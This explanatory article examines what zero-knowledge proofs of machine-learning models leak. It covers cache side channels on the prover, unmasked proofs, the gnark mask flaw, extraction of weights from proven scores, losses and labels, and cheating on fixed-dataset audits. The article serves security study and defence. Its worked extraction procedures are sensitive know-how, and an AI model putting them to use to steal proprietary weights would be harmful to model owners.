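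The test conditions favoured the attacker. Both programs ran on one desktop processor without virtual machines, at a fixed clock speed and each on its own core. The attacker also recorded its practice proofs on the same machine. The attack would probably do worse on a busy cloud server, which would be noisier, although an attacker who watched many proofs of the same model might make up some of the difference.

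Deng and colleagues kept the two target models, VGG16 and ResNet-18, out of the practice set, but other public models share most of their layer configurations, so the practice set still covered between 91.8% and 97.3% of them. The attack can't return a configuration it has never recorded, so an unusual architecture, the kind a company would have most reason to hide, should be harder to recover than these two.

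### When a leaked architecture matters

Many proof systems already publish the architecture. The one by Liang and colleagues does, so its auditor would learn nothing new from ZKCache. The lender also faces little risk, because its scorer is an ordinary logistic model. The attack matters to a company that sells predictions with proofs from a network whose architecture is itself a trade secret. An attacker would still need to extract the weights, but that is easier once the architecture is known.

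A different attack on the prover's computer might reach the weights directly. Deng and colleagues cite 2025 work by Mukherjee, Rechberger and Schofnegger on attacks that target secret values through cache leaks in the arithmetic libraries and hash functions that proof systems use. The usual countermeasure is constant-time code, which goes through the same steps whatever numbers it handles. It protects the values but not the architecture, because the number of multiplications still depends on the filter, with 27 for one and 75 for another.

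Designers of proof systems tend to leave this problem to others. *Zero-Knowledge Model Checking* (2026), a framework for proving that a secret system meets a public specification, refers readers to standard countermeasures for side channels, including the time the prover takes, which may depend on the secret. Relying on these seems reasonable for secret values but too optimistic for a secret architecture, because ZKCache would work even against a prover whose arithmetic was entirely constant-time. Timing can also leak information without a shared machine, since anyone who requests a proof can measure how long it takes to arrive and roughly guess the model's size.

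### Defending the prover

The simplest defence is to generate proofs on a machine that nobody else uses. A lender can do this easily because its proofs take seconds. It should be more careful with hosted services, because whoever generates a proof needs the witness. Zkonduit's *EZKL*, for example, advertises a remote proving service for users who want more speed. If the model is private, the operator of such a service would hold the weights, which is a much larger exposure than a leaked architecture.

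Deng and colleagues designed a defence for companies that have to share machines, which makes different layers look alike. It sorts similar convolutions into groups and runs every layer in a group at the size of the largest. If a group contains a layer with 64 filters and one with 128, the prover runs both with 128 and fills the unused places with zeros. An observer can then tell which group a layer belongs to but not its exact dimensions. Running every layer at the size of the largest in the network would hide more but take far longer, so the developer sets a limit on the extra work.

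In a test with VGG16 on TeleSparse, the defence could increase the work to at most four times the original for any one layer and twice the original overall. It made proving 53% slower and cut the share of layer dimensions that the attack recovered from 92.7% to 24.6%. Layer types remained visible, since hiding them would mean running every possible operation at every step. Deng and colleagues tested the defence against their original attack, and an attack designed to get around the defence might recover more. They told both development teams about the leak before publishing, and the teams acknowledged it and are working with them on fixes.

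### Short proofs without masks

Keeping the prover's computer private doesn't help if the proof itself leaks. Many systems in this field are called zk-SNARKs. A SNARK is a proof that is short and quick to check, and "zk" means that it is also zero-knowledge, which is a separate property. Some users need only the short proof. For instance, Zkonduit lists proving that a public network ran correctly on public data as one of EZKL's uses, and in that case there is nothing to hide. A proof without masks is enough for these users, so a developer can build a useful system and call it "zk" without ever adding masks.

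The sumcheck protocol, which many of these systems use, leaks unless the designer adds something to it. Benno, Centelles and colleagues (2026), in *Jolt Atlas*, write of their own system's sumcheck transcripts that they are "not zero-knowledge, since they reveal the witness". The toy scorer shows how. Its four scaled weights are 4, −2, 1 and −1. At the end of a sumcheck, the lender has to state the value of a combination of these weights that depends on the regulator's random challenges. If the challenges are 2 and 3, the standard formula multiplies the weights by (1−2)(1−3) = 2, (1−2)×3 = −3, 2×(1−3) = −4 and 2×3 = 6, and the lender reports

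2×4 − 3×(−2) − 4×1 + 6×(−1) = 4.

The regulator knows the multipliers 2, −3, −4 and 6, so it has one equation in four unknown weights. After four proofs with different challenges, it would normally have four independent equations and could solve for the whole model. A single proof may be enough, however. Real systems use challenges more than 70 digits long, and with numbers that large, two of the 65,536 possible models from the hash example are very unlikely to fit the same equation. The regulator could try all of them and find the right one.

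In an appendix to the ezDPS paper, Wang and Hoang make the same argument about their own system. They put the public data and the secret weights into one list, z, and a public matrix A describes part of the circuit. Partway through the proof, the client sends a random challenge, and the company replies with

v = a₁z₁ + a₂z₂ + … ,

where the client can compute every coefficient a from A and its own challenge. In ezDPS, a further protocol hides v. Wang and Hoang conclude that without this protection the client could compute values that contain private information about the model. They didn't test this in an experiment, and their wording is somewhat too strong, because one value of v gives the client one equation and not the weights themselves. For a small model, or a client who can request many proofs, the difference hardly matters.

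A proof can't reveal more information than its own length, which limits how much an attacker can learn about a large network from each proof. Ten million weights at 16 bits each occupy 20 megabytes. If unmasked proofs were as long as Kaizen's (1.36 megabytes), an attacker would need at least 15 of them to recover all the weights. The attacker might need more, and solving the resulting equations could be very hard. But a service that attached an unmasked proof to every prediction would send out 15 proofs very quickly.

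Jolt Atlas fixes the problem with a technique called BlindFold. The prover puts its sumcheck messages into Pedersen commitments, so the verifier no longer sees values such as the 4 above. The verifier can't check hidden numbers directly, so the prover writes the verifier's checks as a small circuit of their own. It then takes a random set of numbers that passes a slightly loosened version of the same checks and combines it with the real set:

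combined = real + r × random,

where r is another challenge. The verifier checks the combination, which looks random because one of its parts is. Benno and colleagues describe the extra work as small, so there is little reason to leave this step out when the model is private.

### A missing mask in gnark

Developers can also leave out a mask by mistake. *Two Vulnerabilities in gnark's Groth16 Proofs*, by Malte Leip of the security firm Zellic, describes a case in gnark, a popular general-purpose library for zero-knowledge proofs. Some of the library's proofs included commitments to secret values without the random part that a Pedersen commitment needs. In the small example from the last section, the prover would publish 2⁴ = 16 instead of 2⁴ × 3³ = 18. Anyone could then compute 2⁰, 2¹, 2² and so on until they reached 16, which would show that the secret is 4.

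Leip tested this on a proof that someone knows two numbers below 256 whose product is 11,178. Eight ordered pairs fit, and a zero-knowledge proof should reveal nothing about which pair the prover used. Leip recovered the actual pair, 243 and 46, from the commitments in the proof.

The attack works by guessing, so it is feasible only when there are few possibilities. Most gnark programs use these commitments indirectly, to check that numbers lie within a range, and all such checks share one commitment. In a large program the attacker would have to guess all the numbers at once, which Leip considers infeasible in most cases. So for a model's weights, the missing mask creates much the same risks as an unsalted hash.

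Zellic found the flaw in May 2024 while auditing another company's software. The gnark team fixed it in version 0.11.0 by adding a random value to each commitment. Ordinary testing would not have revealed the flaw, because honest provers could still generate proofs and verifiers accepted them.

A lender can check its own software by proving the same statement twice. If the two proofs are identical, they almost certainly contain no random masks. If they differ, some masks could still be missing. The flawed version of gnark would have passed this check because other parts of its proofs were random.

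### Secrecy failures and soundness failures

The other vulnerability in Leip's article affected the same part of gnark, but it was a failure of soundness. When a proof contained two or more commitments, a dishonest prover could shift amounts between them, keeping the total the same, and get a false statement accepted. A lender could have used this to convince the regulator of an accuracy that its model didn't have, while keeping its weights secret. The missing mask put the lender's weights at risk, but the regulator could still trust the claim.

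People who assess these systems often concentrate on soundness. EZKL's guide to threats, *Security*, describes the goal of a zero-knowledge proof system as complete and sound proofs, and asks users to report soundness issues. It warns that some attacks on a model's outputs can reveal its training data, but it doesn't discuss leaks from the prover's computer. A model owner who relied on it would probably overlook those leaks.

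An audit helps only with the versions and threats it covers. The security firm Trail of Bits spent 11 weeks reviewing EZKL (*Zkonduit EZKL*, 2025). According to Zkonduit, the audit covered version 21.0.0, but Deng and colleagues attacked version 23.0.5, so the audit is not evidence that the later version resists cache attacks. The owner of a secret model should ask an auditor specifically about masks and side channels, because the regulator has no reason to ask for the owner.

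Even if the proof system and the computer are secure, the circuit that the developer writes can leak private values. Veridise's *Private Input Leakage* automatically checks for circuits that tie private values directly to public ones. For example, an engineer at the lender might mark the weighted sum w·x + b as public while fixing a bug and forget to change it back. Every proof would still be zero-knowledge in the strict sense, so P1 would hold, but P2 would fail because the public statement would contain a number computed directly from the weights.

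## What a proven accuracy or loss score reveals

An engineer can fix a circuit that publishes a weighted sum by mistake, but a score is harder to deal with because the regulator asks for it and the lender has to compute it from the weights. For a proof of accuracy, P2 therefore depends on how much a score reveals about the weights. One accuracy score reveals very little. P2 is weaker when the verifier can ask for many scores on data it chooses, and weaker still when it sees a loss instead of a count of correct answers.

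### From hidden predictions to one number

Suppose the regulator's dataset has four loans, with outcomes 1, 0, 1 and 1, where 1 means that the borrower repaid. The lender's committed weights predict 1, 0, 0 and 1. The lender proves each prediction much as it would in a proof of inference, but it commits to the predictions instead of publishing them. Another part of the circuit compares each hidden prediction q with the public outcome y by computing

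1 − (q − y)²,

which is 1 if the prediction is correct and 0 if it is wrong. The circuit adds up the four results, and the lender reveals only the total, 3. The regulator learns that one prediction is wrong but not which one.

Zhang and colleagues published zkDT, an early system of this kind, in 2020. It covers decision trees, which classify a record by comparing one feature at a time with a threshold. *Certified in Theory, Broken in Practice* (Luck, Franzese-McLaughlin and colleagues, 2026) describes how the owner commits to the tree, proves its predictions on many records in one batch, and then proves what proportion of them match the true labels. Liu, Xie and Zhang (2021) extended the idea to image classifiers in *zkCNN*. They took 88.3 seconds to prove a single prediction by VGG16, which had 15 million weights in their version, and could prove its accuracy on 20 images. At that speed,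 proving predictions for 10,000 images one by one would take about ten days.

Small models need far less time. In the benchmarks by South and colleagues, proving one prediction took 0.1 seconds for a linear regression and 46 minutes for a language model with 250,000 weights. A lender with a model as simple as the toy scorer could probably prove its accuracy on 10,000 loans in under half an hour.

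South and colleagues also describe two options for what the owner can publish once the individual proofs exist. The easiest is to bundle them, but the bundle contains the model's output on every test case, and someone could train a copycat model on those outputs. The bundle also lets outsiders check later for problems that the owner didn't test for, such as lower accuracy for some groups of people. The safer option is the further proof that shows only the final score, but it takes more computation, and someone also has to check the code that calculates the score.

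### How much information one score carries

On 10,000 loans, the number of correct predictions can take 10,001 values. A score therefore carries at most

log₂(10,001) ≈ 13.3 bits,

where one bit is the answer to one yes-or-no question. Even the toy scorer, with four weights of 4 bits each, has 16 bits to hide, so a single score would usually leave several possible models. A network with 10 million weights at 16 bits each has 160 million bits, and an attacker would need at least 12 million such scores to recover them all.

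A score usually reveals less than this. If the regulator already expects an accuracy between 88 and 92 percent, only 401 values are likely, so the score reveals under 9 bits. If the lender proves only that its accuracy is at least 90 percent, the regulator learns at most one bit.

However, a few bits can be enough when the attacker has a short list of candidates. Suppose a competitor suspects that a company's private model is one of 50 open-weight models. It can run all 50 on the public test set and compare their scores with the proven one. If the company proved 9,137 correct answers out of 10,000 and exactly one candidate gets 9,137, the competitor has fairly good evidence of a match, although rounding in the proof system might shift the count slightly. This is a weaker version of the test that an unsalted hash allows, and a salt doesn't prevent it. The test works only against models that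 the competitor can already download. For a model trained privately, a single accuracy score on a fixed dataset gives an attacker almost no useful information, and P2 holds.

### Choosing the data

The bit count assumes nothing about the dataset, and a verifier who picks the dataset can decide what those 13 bits describe. The simplest choice is a dataset with one loan. The score is then 1 or 0, the verifier knows which outcome it attached to the loan, and so it learns the model's decision. (With more than two classes, it learns only whether the model chose the class that it attached.)

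A rule that audits must contain many records doesn't solve the problem, because the verifier can repeat them. Take three loans, A, B and C, and build a dataset that contains A once, B twice and C four times. A score of 5 out of 7 is possible in only one way, 4 + 1, so the model was right about A and C and wrong about B. Each further loan needs twice as many copies as the one before. Ten loans need

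1 + 2 + 4 + … + 512 = 1,023 rows,

and thirteen need 8,191. An audit with 10,000 rows can therefore reveal the model's decisions on 13 loans of the verifier's choice, which is almost everything that 13.3 bits allow.

If the lender rejected datasets with duplicates, the verifier could change each copy slightly, for instance by adding ten dollars to the applicant's income, and the model would nearly always make the same decision on all of them. The verifier could also avoid copies by running an audit on 10,000 different loans, then repeating it with one loan's outcome reversed. The score rises by one if the model's decision matches the reversed outcome and falls by one if it doesn't. After the first audit, each further audit of this kind reveals one decision.

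Repeated scores thus act as an oracle that the attacker can query about the model. The attacker learns only the predicted class, not its probability (hard-label access), but this can be enough to build a good copy of some models. This can happen even if the proofs are perfectly zero-knowledge, because all the information comes from the statements being proved.

Some designs encourage owners to let outsiders choose the data. South and colleagues suggest that a user who doubts a model could supply a new test set, and they expect civil liberties organisations to ask for larger audits of this kind. ZkAudit goes further by proving the value of a function that the auditor requests. In *Trustless Audits without Revealing Data or Models*, Waiwitlikhit, Stoica and colleagues (2024) state that the verifier learns nothing about the weights or the training data except the function's output. They note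 that a provider may refuse to take part if the function would reveal the training data.

That refusal is an important protection, but it works best against crude requests, such as a function that returns the first weight. A request for the accuracy on 10,000 loans looks the same whether the loans are a fair sample or a carefully weighted set of 13. The price of a proof may not discourage an attacker either. Waiwitlikhit and colleagues checked whether a small film recommender ranked an item lower than it should, at a cost of $0.42 with 600 sampled items and $10.59 with 14,979.

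### From accuracy to loss

A loss reveals more than a count of correct answers because it depends on the model's probabilities, not only its decisions. For a logistic scorer with the standard loss, a borrower who repaid adds −ln p to the total, where p is the probability the model gave to repayment. If the regulator can ask for the loss on a single made-up loan, it can work out p and then the weighted sum from which the model computed it.

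Four such questions extract the lender's whole model. The regulator first asks for the loss on an applicant whose three features are all zero. The weighted sum is then just the offset, −0.5, and the lender proves a loss of 0.974. The regulator inverts the formula and gets −0.5 back. It then sets one feature at a time to 1:

| Applicant's features | Proven loss | Weighted sum | What the regulator learns |
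|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0, 0) | 0.974 | −0.5 | offset = −0.5 |
| (1, 0, 0) | 0.201 | 1.5 | income weight = 2 |
| (0, 1, 0) | 1.701 | −1.5 | debt weight = −1 |
| (0, 0, 1) | 0.693 | 0 | employment weight = 0.5 |

This extracts the weights exactly, apart from rounding, even if the cryptography has no weakness. A lender that proves its model's losses on datasets the regulator chooses shouldn't regard its weights as secret.

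An auditor can ask the same kind of question about language models, though they are far larger. In zkLLMPoT, which Liang and colleagues published in October 2026, the auditor first chooses the objective (the formula for the score) and a range of acceptable values, then picks the test text after the trainer has committed to the weights. The trainer reveals the score along with the proof, and the auditor accepts if the score is in the range.

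The default objective is the loss on the next token, a token being a word or part of a word. For a text with tokens x₁, x₂, … it is

L = −Σ mᵢ · log p(xᵢ | the tokens before xᵢ).

Each mᵢ is 1 or 0 and marks whether that token counts. Trainers need this mask, for example, to count the tokens of an answer and leave out those of the question when they train a model to answer questions. But if an auditor marks only one token, the sum has one term, and the proven loss is that token's log-probability with the sign reversed. A loss of 0.105 means the model gave the token a probability of e^(−0.105), or about 90 percent.

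Liang and colleagues treat such narrow questions as legitimate. One objective they propose is a membership check, in which the auditor asks for the loss on one sequence, because an unusually low loss suggests that the model memorised it in training. This could help an author find out whether a company used a book. But the proven score can also reveal something about the private training data, which the proof itself hides. Their security model assumes an auditor who follows the procedure while trying to learn the secrets, and the procedure allows the auditor to choose revealing text.

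### From log-probabilities to the final layer

A large table of log-probabilities exposes the structure of a model's final layer, even though a single one reveals little about a billion weights. In 2024, Carlini and colleagues used this to attack commercial language models in *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*.

Before a language model picks a token, it summarises the text so far in a list of d numbers, h. The length d is the model's hidden width. The final layer holds d weights for every token in the vocabulary, and for token t the model computes

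log p(t) = wₜ·h − c.

The constant c makes the probabilities add up to 1. It depends on the text but not on t, so the attacker can remove it by subtracting the log-probability of a fixed reference token.

Suppose a model has a hidden width of 1 and final-layer weights of 0, 1 and 3 for tokens A, B and C. If the hidden state h is 1 on one text, the logits for B and C exceed A's by 1 and 3. If h is 2 on another, they exceed it by 2 and 6. Every text gives a multiple of (1, 3), so the attacker can conclude that the width is 1. The attacker also has the final layer, up to a change of scale and a constant added to all the weights.

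If the model's width is d, every row is a combination of the same d basic rows. The attacker collects rows until each new one is a combination of those already collected. The number of independent rows is then the width. The basic rows also reveal the final layer, up to a change of coordinates that the rest of the model could undo.

Seeing the rows run out requires slightly more than d texts and d tokens. For a width of 2,048, which is common in models with about a billion weights, this means roughly

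2,050 × 2,050 ≈ 4.2 million scores.

The fastest proofs that Liang and colleagues report for models of this size take 41 seconds, so 4.2 million of them in sequence would take almost five and a half years. In zkLLMPoT the auditor wouldn't need these proofs to learn the width, because the architecture is public. The final layer is the more valuable target. With a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, recovering it would take about 65 million scores, one per weight, and 85 years of proving. The attacker would then have about 6 percent of a model with 1.1 billion weights.

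These times assume that the trainer proves every score from scratch. Nearly all the proving time goes into the layers before the last one, and those layers do the same work whichever token the auditor asks about. Liang and colleagues put the output layer at 0.1 to 1.5 percent of the total and note that changing the objective adds little when it reuses the same pass through the model. A trainer that reused this work would need only one full proof for each of the 2,050 texts, which would take about a day in all. By a rough calculation from those percentages, the 4.2 million scores would then take between two days and a month, and recovering the whole final layer would take one to fifteen months. Rounding in the proof's arithmetic would make the table less precise and probably force the attacker to collect more scores. The 41-second proving time also leaves out some operations.

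A trainer would almost certainly notice millions of one-token audits and refuse to answer them. Still, slow proving is a poor safeguard because researchers are working hard to speed it up. A limit on the number of audits would stay effective for longer.

### Why a fixed dataset isn't enough

Proving a single score on one fixed public dataset would prevent such attacks, but Luck and colleagues showed in July 2026 that a dishonest provider can then pass the audit with a useless model.

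In their main example, an insurance company wants to deny most claims but has to pass an accuracy audit on a dataset it has already seen. The company puts every audit record in its training data with the correct label. It then adds near-copies of each record, with one feature moved slightly up or down, and labels them all "deny". It trains a decision tree on this data by the standard method until the tree fits every training record. The tree is right on all the audit records and denies nearly all other claims.

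Luck and colleagues tested a version of this attack on six public datasets, with audit sets of 1,000 records in most cases. In one of the attacks, a model that reached over 99 percent accuracy on the audit data got less than 30 percent on new data from the same source. Most of their evidence concerns decision trees, which memorise easily. A neural network in a smaller test reached 88.82 percent on the audit data and 69.83 percent on new data, which is a much narrower gap but still enough to mislead an auditor. (The toy scorer could hardly cheat this way, because four weights can't memorise 1,000 loans.)

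A proof of training doesn't help, because the company did train the tree correctly and the deception is in the data. Comparing the training data with the audit data doesn't help much either, because the company can add extra copies of the audit records to bring the averages close enough to pass a standard statistical test.

Luck and colleagues examined nine published certification schemes and judged six at least partly vulnerable, including zkDT, zkCNN and ezDPS, whose designers all suggest using public datasets. The cryptography in these systems is sound, and each one proves the accuracy it claims to prove. But the regulator wants to know how the model will do on next year's applicants, which these proofs don't establish.

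In their remedy, the provider commits to the model, the auditor then draws a fresh random sample, and the provider proves the result on that sample. zkLLMPoT uses the same order. The sample has to be fairly large. With 10,000 records and a margin of 2 percentage points, a lender that claims an error of at most 10 percent passes if its error on the sample is at most 12 percent. The regulator can then be confident that the true error is at most 14 percent, with a chance of a wrong result below 1 in 1,000. Halving the margin to 1 point requires 40,000 records.

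The provider usually sees the records during the audit, so the auditor needs new ones next time. This creates a tension with P2. A single score on a famous public dataset reveals almost nothing about the weights, but it is weak evidence of quality. Fresh data makes the evidence stronger, and it also gives the auditor a new question each time, which the auditor can design to reveal as much as possible. Sounder audits can therefore be better tools for extraction. (This is an inference from how the protocols work. Luck and colleagues studied cheating by providers, not extraction by auditors.)

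### Random samples and dishonest auditors

The tension mostly disappears if the auditor actually draws the sample at random and learns only whether the model passed. A model whose true error is at most 10 percent will almost certainly pass, so the result adds nothing to what the lender has already claimed. Luck and colleagues use essentially this argument to prove that their protocol is zero-knowledge. Their simulator, which doesn't have the model, draws its own random sample and produces a passing proof.

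The argument covers an auditor who samples as instructed. Luck and colleagues add that it extends to malicious auditors if the underlying proof system is secure against them. That seems right for an auditor who misbehaves during the proof, but not for one who picks the records dishonestly. If the dataset consists of copies of one loan, the model may pass or fail, and the simulator can't determine which without querying the model, so the result reveals the model's decision on that loan.

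So the lender needs some assurance about where the sample came from. The regulator can't let the lender choose it, but shouldn't have a free choice either. An independent body could collect a large pool of loans and commit to it before the audit. Once the lender has committed to its model, a public source of random numbers would pick the 10,000 loans to use. Waiwitlikhit and colleagues already use public randomness to fix the order in which a model sees its training data. Random selection wouldn't be enough on its own, because if the regulator filled the pool with copies of A, B and C in the proportions 1, 2 and 4, a random sample would keep roughly those proportions.

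### Limiting what each audit reveals

The lender can also reveal less in each result. The table shows the most a verifier could learn from one audit of 10,000 loans, whichever loans it chose, and the fewest audits that could reveal 10,000 decisions.

| What the lender reveals | Most information per audit | Audits needed for 10,000 decisions |
|---|---|---|
| every decision | 10,000 bits | 1 |
| exact number correct | 13.3 bits | 753 |
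| accuracy to the nearest percent | 6.7 bits | 1,502 |
| pass or fail | 1 bit | 10,000 |

Rounding the score removes very little that an honest regulator can use. With 10,000 records, chance alone can easily shift the score a fraction of a point from the true accuracy, so the last digits are mostly noise. Rounding also removes the digits that are most useful to an attacker who has carefully arranged the rows.

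Pass-or-fail proofs are already possible. According to Luck and colleagues, ezDPS can prove that accuracy exceeds a threshold. zkLLMPoT reveals the loss itself, and the auditor compares it with the acceptable range. But the trainer could hide the loss and prove only that it lies in the range, since zkLLMPoT already does this for some intermediate values. The auditor would then learn one bit per audit instead of a log-probability.

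The range must stay fixed, though, because an auditor who can move it can ask whether the loss is above 8, then 4, then 6, halving the uncertainty each time. Sixteen audits would recover a loss to 16 bits. Extracting the final layer this way would take 16 times as many audits as with revealed losses. That delay is useful, but it is weaker protection than "one bit" suggests.

Limiting the number of audits works well for large models. Twelve exact scores a year on 10,000 records carry at most 160 bits, which is negligible compared with 160 million bits of weights. The limit works less well for the lender's toy scorer, whose four 16-bit weights hold only 64 bits. Five exact scores could in principle carry enough information to identify those weights, though in practice they wouldn't quite do so, because multiplying all four weights by the same positive number leaves every decision unchanged.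 For a model this small, controlling the choice of data matters more than limiting the number of audits.

A minimum audit size is useful mainly with random sampling. By itself, it stops the one-loan dataset but not datasets with repeated rows or a reversed outcome. The lender would also have to keep a record of past audits, because a dataset that looks harmless may differ from last month's by a single loan.

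All of these rules require that the lender be able to refuse an audit, and some schemes make refusal expensive. In a 2022 design by Kang and colleagues, which Luck and colleagues describe, the client commits to a test set and both sides deposit money. A provider that fails to prove the required accuracy, or refuses to try, loses its deposit. This discourages providers from exaggerating their models' accuracy, but a provider that declines because it recognises an extraction attempt also loses its deposit. The two sides would need to agree on what counts as a valid test set before either deposits money.

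### Scores can reveal the test labels too

An auditor who can't afford new data for every audit may prefer to keep the old data secret and reuse it. South and colleagues imagine a regulator with a private benchmark that nobody can train on. Luck and colleagues mention that secure multiparty computation could keep audit data hidden during the audit. In this technique, several parties compute a result together without showing one another their inputs.

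The score can also leak the test set's hidden outcomes to the lender. Suppose the lender knows which applicants are in the test set but not which of them repaid. It submits a model and gets a score of 9,137, then submits a second model that changes the decision on only one applicant. If the score rises to 9,138, the second decision was correct, and if it falls to 9,136, the first was. With enough submissions, the lender can learn every outcome and build a model that scores 100 percent even if it predicts poorly for other applicants. Hiding the applicants as well makes this harder, because the lender no longer knows which decision to change. Even so, a regulator that reuses a test set should limit how many models each lender can submit and reveal only whether each one passed.

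## Extracting a model from its proven predictions

A proof of inference reveals more than a proof of accuracy, because its statement includes the model's output on an input that the client may choose. The four queries used to extract the toy scorer's weights from proven losses work just as well on scores. Someone posing as an applicant sets all three features to 0, then sets them to 1 one at a time. The lender returns scores of 0.378, 0.818, 0.182 and 0.5, each with a valid proof that the committed weights produced it.

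The inverse of the sigmoid, ln(p/(1 − p)), turns these scores back into weighted sums of −0.498, 1.503, −1.503 and 0. The first is the offset, and subtracting it from the other three gives weights of 2.001, −1.005 and 0.498. The small errors come from rounding the scores to three decimals. Because the lender doubled its weights to get whole numbers for the proof, every weight is a multiple of 0.5, so the attacker can remove the errors by rounding to the nearest multiple. This recovers the whole model, with weights of 2, −1 and 0.5 and an offset of −0.5.

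An attacker would get the same weights from this calculation without checking the proofs. P1 holds throughout, but P2 is false for this model, and anyone who can request a score can exploit that, not only a regulator.

A logistic scorer with d features has d + 1 unknown numbers, so d + 1 scores are normally enough to recover them. In 2016, Tramèr and colleagues tried this on models they had trained in their own accounts on Amazon's prediction service. Copying a classifier of handwritten digits took 650 queries, 70 seconds and 7 cents, and the copy agreed with the original on every input they tested. Rounding the scores to four or five decimals had no effect on attacks of this kind. Rounding to two or three made the copies worse, but still far better than copies made from labels alone.

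### Returning only the label

ezDPS returns only the predicted class, which its designers say makes extraction 50 to 100 times harder. For the toy scorer, suppose the lender approves anyone with a score of at least 0.5 and tells applicants only the decision. The attacker keeps debt and employment at zero and varies income. The decision flips at an income of 0.25, and ten queries are enough to narrow the flip down to a thousandth of the starting range. Doing the same for the other features gives flips at −0.5 for debt and at 1 for employment. (The features are rescaled, so a negative value just means a low one.)

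At each flip, the feature times its weight exactly cancels the offset. Setting the offset to −1 therefore gives weights of 1/0.25 = 4, 1/(−0.5) = −2 and 1/1 = 1. As with accuracy scores, the overall scale stays hidden, so the true weights and offset could all be half as large. After about 30 queries, the attacker has a perfect copy of the lender's decisions, though not of its probabilities.

The figures of 50 and 100 come from experiments that Tramèr and colleagues ran with similar methods. For two-class logistic models, searching for flips took about 2,050 queries on average, 50 times as many as solving equations from scores. Another method, which trains a copy and then queries the inputs where the copy's predictions are least certain, reached over 99% agreement with 827 queries. For logistic models with more than two classes, the attack from labels took 26,000 queries on average, 100 times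 as many as solving equations.

These multiples sound large because the starting numbers were small. At Amazon's price at the time, 2,050 predictions would have cost 21 cents and 26,000 would have cost $2.60. The figures also come from logistic models, whereas ezDPS uses a support vector machine, which does not output probabilities. Tramèr and colleagues copied two-class support vector machines with curved boundaries to over 99% accuracy, using 2,050 queries on average. Wang and Hoang's reply is therefore accurate as a ratio but offers little reassurance to the owner of a small model.

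### Finding where a network's neurons switch

Neural networks are harder to extract because their weights can't be found by solving a few equations. The exact attacks work on networks built from ReLUs. Each neuron computes a weighted sum, and the ReLU replaces a negative result with zero, so the neuron is either active or inactive. As long as no neuron switches between the two states, the network computes a single linear formula. The attacker looks for the inputs where that formula changes.

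Take a network with two inputs and one hidden neuron,

y = 3 × ReLU(2x₁ − x₂ − 1).

With x₂ at zero, the output stays at 0 until x₁ reaches 0.5 and then rises by 6 for each unit of x₁. The attacker measures the slopes on both sides of this kink and finds that they change from (0, 0) to (6, −3), a multiple of the neuron's weights, (2, −1). The position of the kink gives the offset. The attacker can't separate the neuron's scale from the factor of 3 that follows it, but exact extraction doesn't require that.

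The attacker must determine the neuron's sign separately, because a neuron that computes ReLU(−2x₁ + x₂ + 1) switches along the same line but is active on the other side. In this tiny network, the output is flat on the inactive side, which reveals the sign. In a larger one, other neurons are active on both sides, so neither side is flat. The attacker can still find the sign from precise scores by nudging the input so that the neuron's weighted sum changes. The change reaches the output on the active side, but on the inactive side the ReLU keeps the neuron's output at zero.

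Once the attacker has the first layer, it can compute that layer's outputs for any input and attack the second layer in the same way. It needs those outputs because the surface along which a second-layer neuron switches is flat when plotted against them. Plotted against the network's inputs, the surface bends wherever a first-layer neuron switches. The attacker continues layer by layer, and errors in the early layers carry over into the later ones.

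Carlini, Jagielski and Mironov set out this method in 2020 for networks of any depth. They had to find the signs by trying combinations, whose number doubles with every neuron in a layer. Their largest example had about 100,000 weights in a single hidden layer of 128 neurons. In 2024, Canales-Martínez and colleagues found the signs in polynomial time, meaning the work grows like a fixed power of the network's size instead of doubling with each neuron. Both attacks require the network's raw scores to 64-bit precision, which few services would return.

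### From scores to labels

An attacker who sees only labels can't measure slopes, because the label stays the same on both sides of almost every kink. *Polynomial Time Cryptanalytic Extraction of Deep Neural Networks in the Hard-Label Setting* (Carlini, Chávez-Saab and colleagues, 2024) gets around this by studying the decision boundary, the surface where the predicted class changes from, say, "dog" to "car". The boundary is flat wherever the network behaves like one linear formula, and it usually bends where a neuron switches.

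The attacker picks two inputs with different labels, searches between them for a point on the decision boundary, and then moves along the boundary until it bends. The orientations of the two flat pieces that meet at the bend narrow the weights of the neuron causing it to a plane of possible directions. A second bend from the same neuron usually determines the direction, so the attacker has to work out which bends come from the same neuron.

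Carlini and colleagues applied this to an image classifier with 935,370 weights and 832 hidden neurons. The only earlier attack from labels had worked on networks with four neurons, and would have needed about 2²⁵⁶ steps on this one. But their experiment was a proof of concept that used information from inside the network, which a real attacker wouldn't have. Chen, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Algebraic Cryptanalytic Extraction on Hard-Label Neural Networks*, also point out that the experiment left out the time needed to group the bends. Carlini and colleagues had estimated that grouping a million bends would take weeks. Chen and colleagues estimated from a sample that, on their machine, the original method would need 94 years to group 100,000 bends for the first layer alone.

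Their own method roughly estimates the neuron's direction from each bend and groups bends whose estimates point the same way, which cut the time for that layer to 6.4 hours. They too used inside information to find the bends in this network. On LeNet-5, a small classic image classifier, they worked from labels alone and recovered the convolutional layers in 12.65 hours with about 2.1 billion queries. An earlier attack that used raw scores needed about 164 million queries for the same layers. Withholding the scores therefore multiplied the queries by about 13, less than the 50 to 100 that Wang and Hoang cite, though the two attacks also differ in other ways.

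*Is the Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Model Extraction Really Polynomial?* (Ito, Miura and Todo, 2025) challenged the claim about running time. The attack can learn a neuron's weights only from the bend produced when the neuron switches on or off. Some neurons in trained networks are active on practically every input, and finding an input that turns one off becomes exponentially harder as the network gets deeper. Always-inactive neurons can be left out because they contribute nothing to the output, but leaving out an always-active neuron spoils the recovery of later layers, which depend on its output.

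Their remedy relies on the fact that an always-active neuron passes on its weighted sum unchanged, so its weights merge with those of the next layer. The attacker can recover the combined weights from next-layer neurons that do switch on and off. The copy then matches the original on every input that keeps the always-active neurons active, which is nearly all inputs. Always-active neurons seem to me a real objection to the original polynomial-time claim, but a much weaker one to the attack itself, because the remedy works.

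### An end-to-end attack on trained networks

No one had yet extracted a trained deep network from start to finish using labels alone. Carlini and colleagues later added a complete demonstration, but on an artificial network whose specially constructed weights make the signs easy to find. In September 2026, Ito, Miura and Todo extracted four networks that they had trained in the ordinary way, from start to finish and using only labels (*End-to-End Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Model Extraction Using Efficient Sign Recovery*).

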